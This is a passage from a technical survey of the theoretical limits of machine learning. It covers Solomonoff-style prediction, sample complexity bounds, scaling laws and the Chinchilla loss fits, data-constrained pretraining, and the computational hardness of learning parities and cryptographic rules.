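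*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids this problem by assuming that the process generating the data has limited time to compute. In the paper's model, this unknown process generates T cases one after another. The learner guesses a yes-or-no label for each case and then sees the correct one. A fixed rule determines the labels. It belongs to a known class with VC dimension d, a measure of how many different labellings the rules in the class can produce. The cases can depend on one another, whereas most results in learning theory require them to be independent.

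When cases are not independent, even very simple rules can be impossible to learn. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 gets the label "yes" if it lies above some unknown threshold. An adversary who knows the threshold can always choose the next number from the gap between the highest known "no" and the lowest known "yes", so the earlier labels never determine the next one. But to do this for T rounds, the adversary needs to know the threshold to about T binary digits, so only a long program can generate such cases for many rounds.

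The algorithm relies on a universal simulator, which in essence picks a program at random, with shorter ones more likely, and runs it for a limited time. A simplified account of the algorithm is as follows:

1. Draw many cases from the simulator.
2. List all the labellings that rules in the class can give them. N cases have at most about Nᵈ such labellings, far fewer than the 2ᴺ that would otherwise be possible. Fit a rule to each.
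3. Predict the real labels with one of these rules, picked at random according to its weight.
4. After each real label, reduce the weight of every rule that got it wrong, and repeat from step 3.

A single algorithm of this kind learns the class under every process that a program can sample in time p(T), where p is a polynomial fixed in advance. Its running time is polynomial in Tᵈ and p(T). If K is the length of the shortest program that samples the process within that time, the expected number of mistakes is at most a constant times

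d log T + d × K² × 2ᴷ.

The second term does not grow with T, so the share of wrong predictions falls towards zero. Voitovych and colleagues compare the result to Levin search, since not knowing the process puts the learner at only a limited disadvantage.

With K = 20 and d = 1, the second term is about 420 million. If the unstated constant is 1, the guarantee would be empty for sequences shorter than that. With d = 10 and 1,000 cases, Tᵈ is 10³⁰. A slower algorithm replaces K² × 2ᴷ with K, but its running time is exponential in T.

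The theorem also assumes a subroutine that finds a rule in the class to fit any consistent set of labelled examples, and it does not count the subroutine's running time. For some classes, finding such a rule may be the hard part. The true rule must also belong to the class. If it does not, no learner that can only draw complete sequences from a simulator can guarantee good results, even for thresholds.

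A learner that could sample continuations of the sequence it has actually seen would do much better. It could tolerate labels that fit no rule exactly, and its running time would no longer be exponential in d. For the universal simulator, sampling these continuations would require working out which short programs fit the past, and standard cryptographic assumptions imply that no fast method can do that. The sampling is feasible for more specific processes, such as a physical system that follows linear equations with random disturbances.

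### Coming close to the ideal

Training can approximate an ideal mixture without explicitly searching through programs. Suppose the training sequences come from many environments, each with some probability. The predictor with the lowest average loss is then the mixture of these environments, weighted by their probabilities. If the weights were Solomonoff's, perfect training would produce Solomonoff's predictor. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask what happens if training is only nearly perfect.

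Let η (eta) be the number of bits by which the predictor's loss over the whole sequence exceeds the ideal mixture's, averaged over all environments. Li and Teng prove that in an environment of complexity K, the predictor's total squared error is at most of order K + η × 2ᴷ. They also prove that for infinitely many environments, some predictor with an excess loss of at most η has an error of that order.

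To construct such a predictor, take an environment that always produces the same sequence. Find an opening of that sequence to which the ideal mixture gives a very small probability q, and replace the next N predictions after it with coin flips. Averaged over all environments, this increases the loss by at most qN bits, because the opening is rare in other environments. In the chosen environment, all N predictions are no better than chance.

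With η = 0.01 and q = 2⁻³⁰, N can be almost 11 million. Li and Teng sum the squared errors for both possible symbols, so each coin flip adds 1/2 and the total is over 5 million. If the environment's own weight is also about 2⁻³⁰, the ideal predictor's total error is at most about 21.

Averaged over the environments in proportion to their training weights, the imperfect predictor's total squared error exceeds the ideal one's by at most η × ln 2, or about 0.007 in this example. A third theorem covers the cases in between. For a family of environments that makes up 1 per cent of the training distribution, the average total error is at most about 9 higher than that of an ideal predictor for the family. Raising the family's share to 10 per cent would lower this bound to about 3 if η stayed the same, which is an argument for adding synthetic data on important but rare tasks.

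A predictor can therefore perform well on average and very poorly on rare tasks, so a language model whose loss is close to the lowest possible could still improve a lot on unusual problems. But the theorem only shows that such predictors exist. Its proof constructs them by deliberately spoiling predictions, and does not imply that ordinary training does the same. Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, which they then checked and revised themselves.

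### Do language models approximate the ideal?

Language models also learn by reducing their loss on sequences from many sources, and some researchers regard them as practical versions of Solomonoff's predictor. Wan and Mei argue for this view by turning a trained model into a program that reproduces a given text. The program contains a compressed copy of the text and uses the model to decompress it. The length of the compressed copy in bits is roughly the model's loss on the text, summed over its tokens. As training lowers the loss, these programs get shorter and their weights in Solomonoff's mixture increase. Wan and Mei conclude that training approximates Solomonoff's prior and that next-token prediction approximates his method of induction.

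They also used the theory to choose worked examples for a model's prompt. In text classification tests, the examples the model had been least confident about improved its answers more than those it had been most confident about, particularly for smaller models. This fits their account, but many other theories of learning would also predict that learners gain more from surprising examples.

In a 2024 experiment, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained several kinds of neural network on the output of random programs for a universal machine. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), transformers predicted these data better than the other networks. They did worse on sequences of lengths absent from the training data, which the paper attributes to how they encoded positions.

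In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim reply that the training objective rewards a model only for matching the probabilities in its training data and gives no extra weight to shorter programs. If a trained model is biased toward simple explanations, the bias must come from the data, the network design or the training procedure. In the Grau-Moya experiment, for example, it came from the data, which the researchers generated with random programs. Zenil and colleagues accept that a transformer could learn something like Solomonoff's method, but deny that low loss is evidence that it has done so.

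They also identify a gap in Wan and Mei's argument. The programs Wan and Mei construct contribute part of the weight in Solomonoff's mixture, and training increases that part. To conclude that the model's predictions are close to Solomonoff's, one must assume that all other programs together hardly matter. Wan and Mei state this assumption in a later version of their paper.

Another weakness is that Wan and Mei leave the model's parameters out of the program's length by building them into the universal machine. For a model with 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each, this can change complexities by up to 1.6 trillion bits, which would make the guarantee on total error useless for all but the largest bodies of text.

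Zenil and colleagues also report tests of 26 language models with between 0.8 and 35 billion parameters. The tests had the models continue sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, and compared them with a small version of Solomonoff's mixture that a computer can calculate exactly. This mixture contains 177,591 programs, weighted by length, and gives a weight of 0.10 to a simple predictor that looks only at how often each digit has appeared so far. Because of that weight, the mixture's total loss cannot exceed the simple predictor's by more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.

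After 24 digits, each model had exceeded this limit on at least one sequence. On their worst sequences, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the simple predictor, the median model 36.5 bits and the worst model 128 bits. When the researchers extended the sequences to 256 digits for six models, the gap levelled off at about 7 to 13 bits for three and kept growing for the other three.

A gap that levels off is compatible with a Solomonoff-like mixture that gives the simple predictor less weight. A gap of 13 bits corresponds to a weight of about 1/8,000, and Solomonoff's own mixture might give the predictor even less. The gaps that kept growing are stronger evidence against the idea that the models predict like such a mixture, though they were measured over only 256 digits. In most cases the tests also ruled out any weighted mixture of the 177,591 programs as the source of a model's predictions.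 But Solomonoff's full mixture would fail that test too, because it includes programs outside the set.

The measurements depend on how the digits were presented. In one model family, an apparent trend with size largely disappeared when the researchers put a space after each digit. They also considered only the probabilities that a model gave to the three digits, which for one model meant ignoring up to 83 per cent of the total probability. They conclude that the tests show no effect of model size in either direction.

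In a separate experiment, Zenil and colleagues compared ways of predicting the next 64 bits of a sequence from its first 16. A small transformer trained on those 16 bits alone was right 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. A mixture of candidate programs that gave shorter ones more weight reached 65 per cent, but one that weighted every program that fitted the data equally reached 75 per cent. Having the right kind of candidates evidently mattered more here than preferring short ones, though the result for a transformer trained on 16 bits is weak evidence about large language models.

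*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) treats Solomonoff's method as a useful starting point for understanding transformers, but notes that the two are not mathematically equivalent in general and that the method's guarantee does not automatically apply to transformers.

Even if language models approximate Solomonoff's predictor, nobody can prove that one has reached the limit on a particular large text. In the 1970s Gregory Chaitin showed that a consistent formal system cannot prove that any specific object's Kolmogorov complexity is above a certain constant, which depends on the system. For the usual systems of mathematics, that constant is tiny compared with the size of a training set. Researchers can prove that a text is more compressible than they thought by finding a shorter program for it, but they cannot prove that no shorter one exists.

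## How little data could a learner need?

Even with unlimited computation, Solomonoff's method makes mistakes early in a sequence, because the first few symbols fit many programs that continue the sequence differently. A shortage of data limits every learner in this way. A learner's sample complexity is the number of examples it needs to reach a given accuracy, and for some tasks mathematicians have proved a minimum that extra computation cannot reduce.

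### A minimum number of examples

Suppose a learner sees random cases with correct yes-or-no labels and knows that the true rule belongs to a certain class. The more flexible the class, the more examples it takes to find the rule. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of cases that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Threshold rules, which label every number above some value "yes", can give a single number either label but cannot label the lower of two numbers "yes" and the higher one "no", so their VC dimension is 1. Rules that label an interval "yes" can label any two numbers in every possible way but cannot label the outer two of three numbers "yes" and the middle one "no", so their VC dimension is 2.

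Let d be the VC dimension, ε the highest acceptable error rate, and δ the acceptable risk of exceeding it. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, gives the known lower bound on the number of examples, for ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100, as the larger of

(d − 1)/(32ε) and ((1 − ε)/ε) × ln(1/δ).

This is (d + log(1/δ))/ε, up to a constant factor. A proof in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) shows where the d/ε term comes from. In the proof, one case turns up with probability 1 − 4ε, and d rare cases, which the class can label in any way, share the remaining 4ε. A learner can only guess the label of a rare case it has not seen, and half of its guesses will be wrong, so it must see at least half of the rare cases to get its average error down to ε. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, only 4 per cent of examples are rare cases, so collecting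 500 different ones takes at least 12,500 examples on average.

Hanneke also found an algorithm that needs only a constant multiple of the lower bound. It trains many classifiers on overlapping parts of the data and takes a majority vote. So if only the number of examples matters, a best possible learner exists for this kind of task, up to a constant factor. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) explains that ε² replaces ε in the formula when no rule in the class is exactly right, for instance because some labels are wrong. Getting within 1 percentage point of the best rule in the class then takes roughly 100 times as many examples.

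These results do not give a useful minimum for language models. The lower bound applies to the hardest distribution of cases, and real text is surely easier. Large neural networks can represent an enormous class of rules, but a learner with better built-in assumptions could search a smaller one. Nobody knows the smallest class that contains good rules for predicting language.

### Who chooses the examples

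The bound also assumes that the examples arrive at random. Take a threshold somewhere between 0 and 1, and numbers spread evenly over that range. Among n random labelled numbers, the highest "no" lies about 1/n below the threshold on average. A learner that uses this number as its estimate needs about 1,000 labels for an average error of 0.001. (Hanneke's formula gives about 4,600, because it requires 99 per cent confidence under any distribution.)

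A learner that can pick the numbers itself needs only nine labels. It asks about 0.5 first, then about the middle of whichever half contains the threshold, and so on. After nine labels the threshold lies in an interval 1/512 wide, whose midpoint is within 0.001 of it. No method can guarantee that accuracy with eight labels, by the same kind of counting as for sorting. Eight labels allow at most 256 sets of answers and so at most 256 estimates, which cannot come within 0.001 of every number between 0 and 1.

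A teacher who knows the threshold can convey it with two examples, one just below it and one just above. If an adversary who knows the threshold chooses the examples instead, they may never let the learner locate it. However, Voitovych and colleagues show that an exact simulator of the process generating the examples would let a learner do about as well as it would with independent examples.

Choosing the examples does not always save so much data. If the "yes" cases fill an unknown interval 0.001 wide, a learner may have to check 1,000 numbers before it finds the first "yes".

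### Why dimension matters

Many tasks require learning a function that predicts a number from several inputs. The learner can infer nothing about the function's values between its examples unless it assumes that the function is smooth, so that similar inputs give similar outputs. The minimax rate is how fast the best method's error falls as the number of examples grows, for the hardest function that the assumption allows.

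If a function's values at any two inputs differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them, one way to estimate it is to divide the input space into cells of width h and average the noisy examples in each cell.

1. Using one value for a whole cell causes a squared error of order h².
2. With n examples and d inputs, each cell contains about n × hᵈ examples. Noise in their average adds a squared error of order 1/(n × hᵈ).
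3. Making h smaller reduces the first error and increases the second. They are equal when h²⁺ᵈ = 1/n, which gives a total squared error of order n^(−2/(2+d)).

In 1982 Charles Stone proved that no method has a better worst-case rate. Halving the squared error takes 2.8 times as many examples with one input, 64 times as many with ten, and over 10¹⁵ times as many with 100. For smoother functions, the rate improves to n^(−2b/(2b+d)), where b measures smoothness, but it still worsens as the number of inputs, d, grows.

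Photographs have many thousands of pixels, but most combinations of pixels look like noise, and real photographs lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions. Learning from them would be hopeless if every pixel could vary freely. In *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, Havrilla and Liao (2024) cite an estimate of about 40 dimensions for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

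Some researchers derive the exponents of scaling laws from this smaller dimension, d. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) predict that, with plentiful data, loss falls as N^(−4/d), where N is the number of parameters. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) traces the exponent for data to the same dimension. Havrilla and Liao proved that, with n training samples, a suitable transformer's squared error falls at least as fast as n^(−2/(2+d)), apart from logarithmic factors. They then trained models with 125 million parameters on three text collections and found exponents between 0.1 and 0.15, within about 0.02 of their predictions.

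This agreement is weaker evidence for a limit than it looks. Havrilla and Liao estimated d from the internal representations of trained models, so their estimates depend on the models as well as the text. For one collection, the estimate rose from about 16 to 20 as the models grew. Their theorem guarantees a rate for one kind of learner, but it doesn't rule out another learning faster.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from two measurements of the text itself. As a reader sees more preceding tokens, uncertainty about the next one falls towards its limit in proportion to n^(−γ), where n is the number of tokens seen. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls in proportion to n^(−β). The exponent for data follows in three steps:

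1. In a training set of P tokens, chance correlations are of order 1/√P. A learner can therefore detect real ones only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)).
2. If it makes good use of everything within that distance and nothing beyond, its reducible loss is about that distance raised to the power −γ.
3. Reducible loss therefore falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

The formula gives an exponent of 0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by language models, and 0.141 for WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles. Halving the reducible loss would take about 42 times as much text for TinyStories and 136 times as much for WikiText. Small transformers trained on these collections followed the predicted curves closely.

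Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that the statistics of a dataset may set a fundamental limit on language models. But they also report that convolutional networks, an older design for processing images, learn some artificial data faster than the theory allows. Their tests on real text covered correlations over only a few tens of tokens. Even if the exponent in the scaling law is fixed, better methods could still reduce the law's constant factor, and so the amount of data needed.

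### The Chinchilla formula

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N⁰·³⁴ + 410.7/D⁰·²⁸

The loss is measured in nats per token, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Developers used the formula to divide computation between model size and data, which made training more efficient. Hoffmann's group used its findings to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

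In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. Their own fit was 1.8172 + 482.01/N⁰·³⁴⁷⁸ + 2085.43/D⁰·³⁶⁵⁸. For Chinchilla, the two versions give:

| Part of the loss | 2022 constants | Epoch AI's constants |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Due to limited model size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
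| Due to limited data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total (before rounding) | 1.937 | 1.974 |

The totals are close, but Epoch AI's re-estimate halves the loss attributed to limited data. If the estimates of irreducible loss are right, no improvement in methods, model size or data could reduce Chinchilla's loss by more than 13 per cent using the original constants, or 8 per cent using Epoch AI's.

The irreducible part of the loss is an extrapolation, however. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the same type of formula to another text collection and estimated this part at 1.35, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.0 to 1.6. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, got values between 1.89 and 1.96 on a third collection. Losses on different texts, split into tokens differently, are not directly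 comparable, but the wide interval in the 2026 fit shows how uncertain such an estimate can be. All these fits also come from transformers that can use only a limited amount of the preceding text. A model that can use more of it, or a learner that finds patterns transformers miss, might achieve a loss below these estimates.

### The entropy of English

The entropy of a text source is the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach on it. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated it for English by asking a person to guess each letter of a passage until the guess was right. The first guess was right about 80 per cent of the time when the person could see the preceding 100 letters. Shannon calculated from the number of guesses each letter took that the entropy was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

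Language models are now near the bottom of this range, judging by how far they can compress text. The compressed length is roughly the model's total loss. In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.3 per cent of their original size, or about 0.66 bits per byte. The formula predicts a similar loss for Chinchilla, about 0.7 bits per character at four characters per token. The irreducible part is 0.61 with the 2022 constants and 0.66 with Epoch AI's.

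The comparison with Shannon is rough. His text had no punctuation or capital letters, while the Wikipedia file contains formatting codes that are easy to predict. Chinchilla had probably seen some of the articles in training, and the 8.3 per cent excludes the size of the model, about 140 gigabytes. Shannon's lower figure of 0.6 bits is also not a proven minimum. It assumes that his subject guessed as well as possible, and a predictor that knows more or sees more than 100 letters could do better.

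### Training on a fixed amount of text

Kim and colleagues estimate that computation spent on training grows fourfold a year while web text grows by 3 per cent. They therefore asked how low the loss could go with a fixed 200 million tokens and unlimited computation. (People learn to speak from far less language than today's large models use.) They compared three methods:

- The standard method repeats the text and enlarges the model. Eventually the model memorises its training text and does worse on new text. The best loss was 3.75.
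- Weight decay shrinks a model's parameters during training, which discourages memorisation. With up to 30 times the usual amount, loss kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated 3.43.
- An ensemble averages the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text. With both the number and the size of the models unlimited, the estimated loss was 3.17.

The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the last figure. Since that figure is an estimate of a limit, the best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained is firmer evidence. It combined five models with 1.4 billion parameters each and did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text. The team also distilled eight models into one that was an eighth of their total size and kept 83 per cent of the gain.

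In another experiment, they trained a model on the original text mixed with text generated by a teacher of the same size, and the new model outperformed the teacher. The teacher had learned only from the same 200 million tokens, so its output contained no new information about the world. Ordinary training had evidently left some of the text's information unused.

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens. The loss of all three methods fell with similar exponents, between 0.23 and 0.24, which suggests that better methods reduce the data needed by the same factor at every scale. This fits the idea that the text determines the exponent and the method determines the constant. But today's models train on thousands of times more text than these experiments covered.

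Qin and colleagues found that the benefit of reusing text shrinks with scale. They trained models with up to 600 million parameters on repeated or paraphrased text and calculated how much fresh text the additional tokens were worth. The total value levelled off as they added more tokens. By their fitted formula, a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion fresh tokens could gain the equivalent of about 48 billion more from endless repetition. For a model with Chinchilla's size and data, the formula gives a gain equivalent to only about 60 per cent more fresh text, though this extrapolates to a model more than 100 times larger than any they tested. These results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues, whose largest gains came from ensembles, which Qin and colleagues did not test.

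A common rule is that up to four passes through the same text are almost as good as fresh text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) traces this rule to work from 2023. Qin and colleagues expect it to hold only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 tokens per parameter, and they recommend fewer passes for larger models.

Another way to get more from a fixed amount of text is to hide random parts of it. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models to predict the next token both from the complete preceding text and from a version with some tokens masked. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. They also found that a shortage of text hurts larger models more. The Chinchilla formula cannot represent this effect because it adds separate terms for model size and data, so it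 is a poor guide to the lowest loss achievable with a fixed amount of text.

### Choosing and making data

Random examples become less useful as a learner improves. In the threshold problem, fewer random numbers fall into the gap that still contains the threshold. Real data are similar, and *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) cites 2022 work by Ben Sorscher and colleagues as showing that some examples are worth more than others. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, Sorscher's group progressed faster than a power law by selecting data, both in theory and in experiments. An exponent measured on randomly chosen text therefore does not limit a learner that selects what it reads.

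Developers can also have a model rewrite existing text. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) reports that models trained partly on a same-sized model's rewrites of their training data beat the best models trained on the original text alone. This held at every size tested, up to 3 billion parameters. When fresh text was plentiful and a stronger outside model did the rewriting, the best share of rewrites rose from under 10 per cent at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32 per cent at 10²² FLOP, even after counting the compute used for rewriting.

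Qin and colleagues are more pessimistic and predict that paraphrasing will not help models of 7 billion parameters or more. But they extrapolated from much smaller models, and the rewriting experiments without outside help used models of at most 3 billion parameters, so neither result settles whether paraphrasing helps large models.

When another model writes a student model's training text, the student's token count leaves out the data used to train that other model. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs, reports that the company's synthetic dataset beats filtered web text at equal computation and produces competitive models from a fraction of the usual data. But any knowledge the dataset took from the models used to make it depends on those models' training data. In small experiments with a fixed amount of real text, *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional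 Linear Regression* (2026) found that synthetic text from a good teacher model reduced the loss and text from a poor one increased it, even after further training on real text.

Some useful synthetic data contain no language. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial sequences and then on ordinary text. At 3 billion parameters, the artificial sequences reduced the amount of ordinary text needed by at least 21 billion tokens. The sequences carried no facts about the world, so they must have made the models better learners. The gains did not consistently track how well the models judged grammar, so Yamaguchi and colleagues recommend designing such sequences to teach models to retrieve information from far back in a text.

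### Loss and ability

A floor on loss does not set a floor on errors at useful tasks, because loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them are easy or unimportant. Suppose one token in 1,000 determines whether a solution is right, and a model raises its probability for that token from 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent. Its average loss falls by only about 0.006 nats, roughly 4 per cent of Chinchilla's reducible loss using Epoch AI's constants. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, masking reduced the largest model's loss only from 3.347 to 3.317, but its score rose by 10.2 percentage points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and by 2.2 points on SciQ, a set of science questions. Part of the BoolQ gain may be luck, since small models often do little better than guessing on such questions.

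Much of the irreducible loss comes from choices that nobody needs a model to predict, such as the name a novelist gives a character. A model could predict human text as well as possible and still write worse proofs than another system, because the loss measures how well the model predicts what people wrote, including their mistakes.

An AI system can also obtain data that no existing text contains. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. A system that writes software can run its programs to see whether they work, and a proof checker can test any number of attempted proofs. Like the learner that finds a threshold with nine questions, such systems can choose the most informative experiments. They need less human data, but they use computation to generate their own, and physical experiments also take time and equipment.

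## How little computation could a learner need?

By the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, training Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 420 billion per token. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same estimate. Knowing the minimum amount of data a learner needs does not tell us how much of that computation was necessary. For some rules, such as parity, the standard example, a few dozen data points contain enough information to identify the right answer, but finding it can take an enormous amount of computation.

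### Ten unknown bits

Suppose each example is a string of 100 random bits, and its label is the parity of ten of them, which is 1 if an odd number of those ten bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner knows that ten bits matter but not which ones, so it has about 1.7 × 10¹³ candidates. Each label provides at most one bit of information, so no learner can always succeed with fewer than 44 examples. Sixty are almost certainly enough, because a given wrong candidate matches all 60 labels with probability 2⁻⁶⁰.

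Many learners use data only through averages, such as the share of examples in which a guess matches the label. For parity, these averages don't show when a guess is nearly right. A guess with nine of the ten correct bits and one wrong bit differs from the label whenever the wrong bit differs from the missing one, which happens half of the time. A guess with no correct bits is also wrong half of the time. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) notes that such a learner therefore can't tell any of the wrong answers apart.

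Michael Kearns's statistical query model turns this observation into a lower bound. In the model, a learner never sees individual examples. It asks for the average of some quantity over all possible examples, and gets an answer that may be off by up to a tolerance τ (tau). The argument runs as follows:

1. The squares of a query's correlations with all the different parities add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation above τ with the query.
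2. For every other parity, the answer may be the same as for random labels. In the worst case, a query rules out only 1/τ² candidates.
3. With N candidates, the learner needs about τ²N queries.

With a tolerance of τ = 0.01, each query rules out at most 10,000 candidates, so the learner needs about 1.7 billion queries. A smaller tolerance reduces the number of queries but increases the number of examples each query needs, because estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples. Whatever the tolerance, the number of queries times the examples per query is at least about 1.7 × 10¹³.

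Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, needs only about a million steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that it treats each example as an equation. In a three-bit version, suppose the inputs 110 and 010 both have the label 1. Adding them bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives the input 100 with the label 0, so the first bit is not relevant. With 100 unknowns and slightly more than 100 examples, elimination clears 100 columns, each time adding one equation of 100 bits to up to 100 others, for a total of about 100 × 100 × 100 steps. The lower bound for statistical queries does not apply because elimination combines individual examples, which statistical queries cannot do.

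However, elimination needs more than the minimum number of examples. With only 60, it leaves about a trillion solutions, and almost certainly just one of them has exactly ten 1s. To find it, a learner can compute the labels that each of the 75 million sets of five bits would produce, then look for two sets whose labels add up to the real ones. This takes far more work than elimination with 100 examples. Chen, Shu and Zhou know of no polynomial-time method when about log n of n bits matter and the number of examples grows more slowly than n (*Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise*, 2024).

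### Does the bound cover gradient descent?

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, the computer calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the average loss on a batch of examples, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. These averages resemble statistical queries. *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a conversion that counts one query per parameter at each step. A model with a billion parameters makes 1.7 × 10¹³ queries in 17,000 steps, so the bound would not stop it from learning the parity of ten bits out of 100. If the parity could involve any subset of the 100 bits, there would be about 10³⁰ candidates, and a tolerance of 0.01 would require about 10²⁶ queries.

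The conversion works only for some forms of gradient descent. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, found that it depends on the batch size b and the rounding error ρ in the gradients. If b is well above log n/ρ², where n is the number of input bits, gradient descent can learn no more than statistical queries can. If b is below 1/(8ρ), gradient descent on a suitable network can imitate any learning algorithm, including elimination. For 100 bits and gradients rounded to multiples of 1/256, the first limit is a few hundred thousand examples, ignoring a constant factor, and the second is 32. The theorems don't settle what happens at batch sizes between these limits.

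A "suitable network" is one whose designers have already built the faster algorithm into it. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as a contrived design that behaves like a general computer running elimination. The paper also reports that standard training fails to learn even a single fixed parity, such as the parity of all the bits, with a moderate number of bits. The query bound doesn't explain this failure, because it applies only to learners that must handle every parity.

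Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, prove limits for ordinary gradient descent with one example per step, without using queries. They consider labels that depend on only a few directions in a space of d dimensions. Until the network's first layer aligns with those directions, the useful part of each gradient is tiny compared with the noise, so the weights move almost at random. For some periodic functions, which resemble parity, the number of examples a two-layer network needs grows faster than any polynomial in d. Barzilai and Shamir also list problems on which gradient descent does better than query bounds would suggest.

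On small parity problems, real networks come close to the query bound. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on strings of up to 30 bits, of which up to four determined the answer. For every combination of network, problem size and batch size they tested, at least one learning rate succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. The error usually stayed at chance level for a long time and then fell suddenly, although the weights had been moving towards the solution throughout.

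*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a variant of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient matches the statistical query lower bound on a two-layer network. For this problem, gradient descent is close to the best possible method based on averages, but Gaussian elimination is much faster.

### Adding noise

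Now suppose that 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. Elimination adds labels together, so their errors accumulate. If each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of s labels is right with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2η)ˢ,

as Blum, Kalai and Wasserman show in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*. With η = 0.1, a sum of eight labels is right 58 per cent of the time. A sum of 50 labels, about as many as elimination combines for 100 bits, is right 50.0007 per cent of the time.

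A learner can instead pick 100 examples at random, solve them as if all their labels were correct, and test the solution on further examples. This takes about 38,000 attempts on average, which is easy for a computer. With 1,000 bits, it would take nearly 10⁴⁶ attempts.

Blum and colleagues found a method that scales better by keeping the sums short. For 100 bits, it could work like this:

1. Draw about 134 million examples and divide each into four blocks of 25 bits.
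2. Add together pairs of examples that have the same last block. The sums have only zeros there.
3. Do the same with the third block and then the second. Each remaining sum now combines eight examples, and only its first block can contain 1s.
4. Look for a sum whose only 1 is the first bit. Its label shows whether that bit matters, and is right 58 per cent of the time. Repeat with new examples, take a majority vote, and then do the same for the other bits.

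With the best choice of block size, the time and the number of examples both grow as 2 to the power of a constant times n/log n. Chen and colleagues still describe this as the best known result when the noise rate is constant. If the learner has only polynomially many examples, the best known exponent rises to order n/log log n, so here too learning from less data takes more computation.

When only k of the n bits matter, trying every candidate takes roughly (n/k)ᵏ steps. The best method for high noise lowers the exponent from k to ωk/3, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. The lower exponent was about 0.79k with the record value of ω before October 2026 and would be 0.75k with OpenAI's value of 9/4.

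Nobody has proved that noisy parity is hard, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP. Cryptographers still trust the assumption enough to build codes on it. There is a proven limit on every algorithm that learns parity, but it concerns memory. Finzi and colleagues cite Ran Raz's theorem that, for strings of n bits, a learner whose memory grows more slowly than n² bits needs exponentially many random examples, even without noise. Gaussian elimination stores about n² bits, which is only 10,000 for strings of 100 bits.

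### Rules that cryptography hides

In 1989 Kearns and Leslie Valiant used cryptography to show that much broader classes of rules are hard to learn. In a public-key code, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Suppose the inputs are encrypted messages and the label is one bit of the original message. Anyone can make such examples by encrypting messages. An efficient learner that could use them to predict the bit for new encrypted messages would break the code. Yet the rule is simple, because a short program containing the key can compute it.

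Kearns and Valiant showed that, for some codes, a neural network with only a few layers can represent this rule. Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov later extended the argument to networks with a single hidden layer. Abbe and colleagues cite both results for the conclusion that, if one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time learner can learn every rule that a polynomial-time program can compute. This holds whatever form the learner's predictions take.

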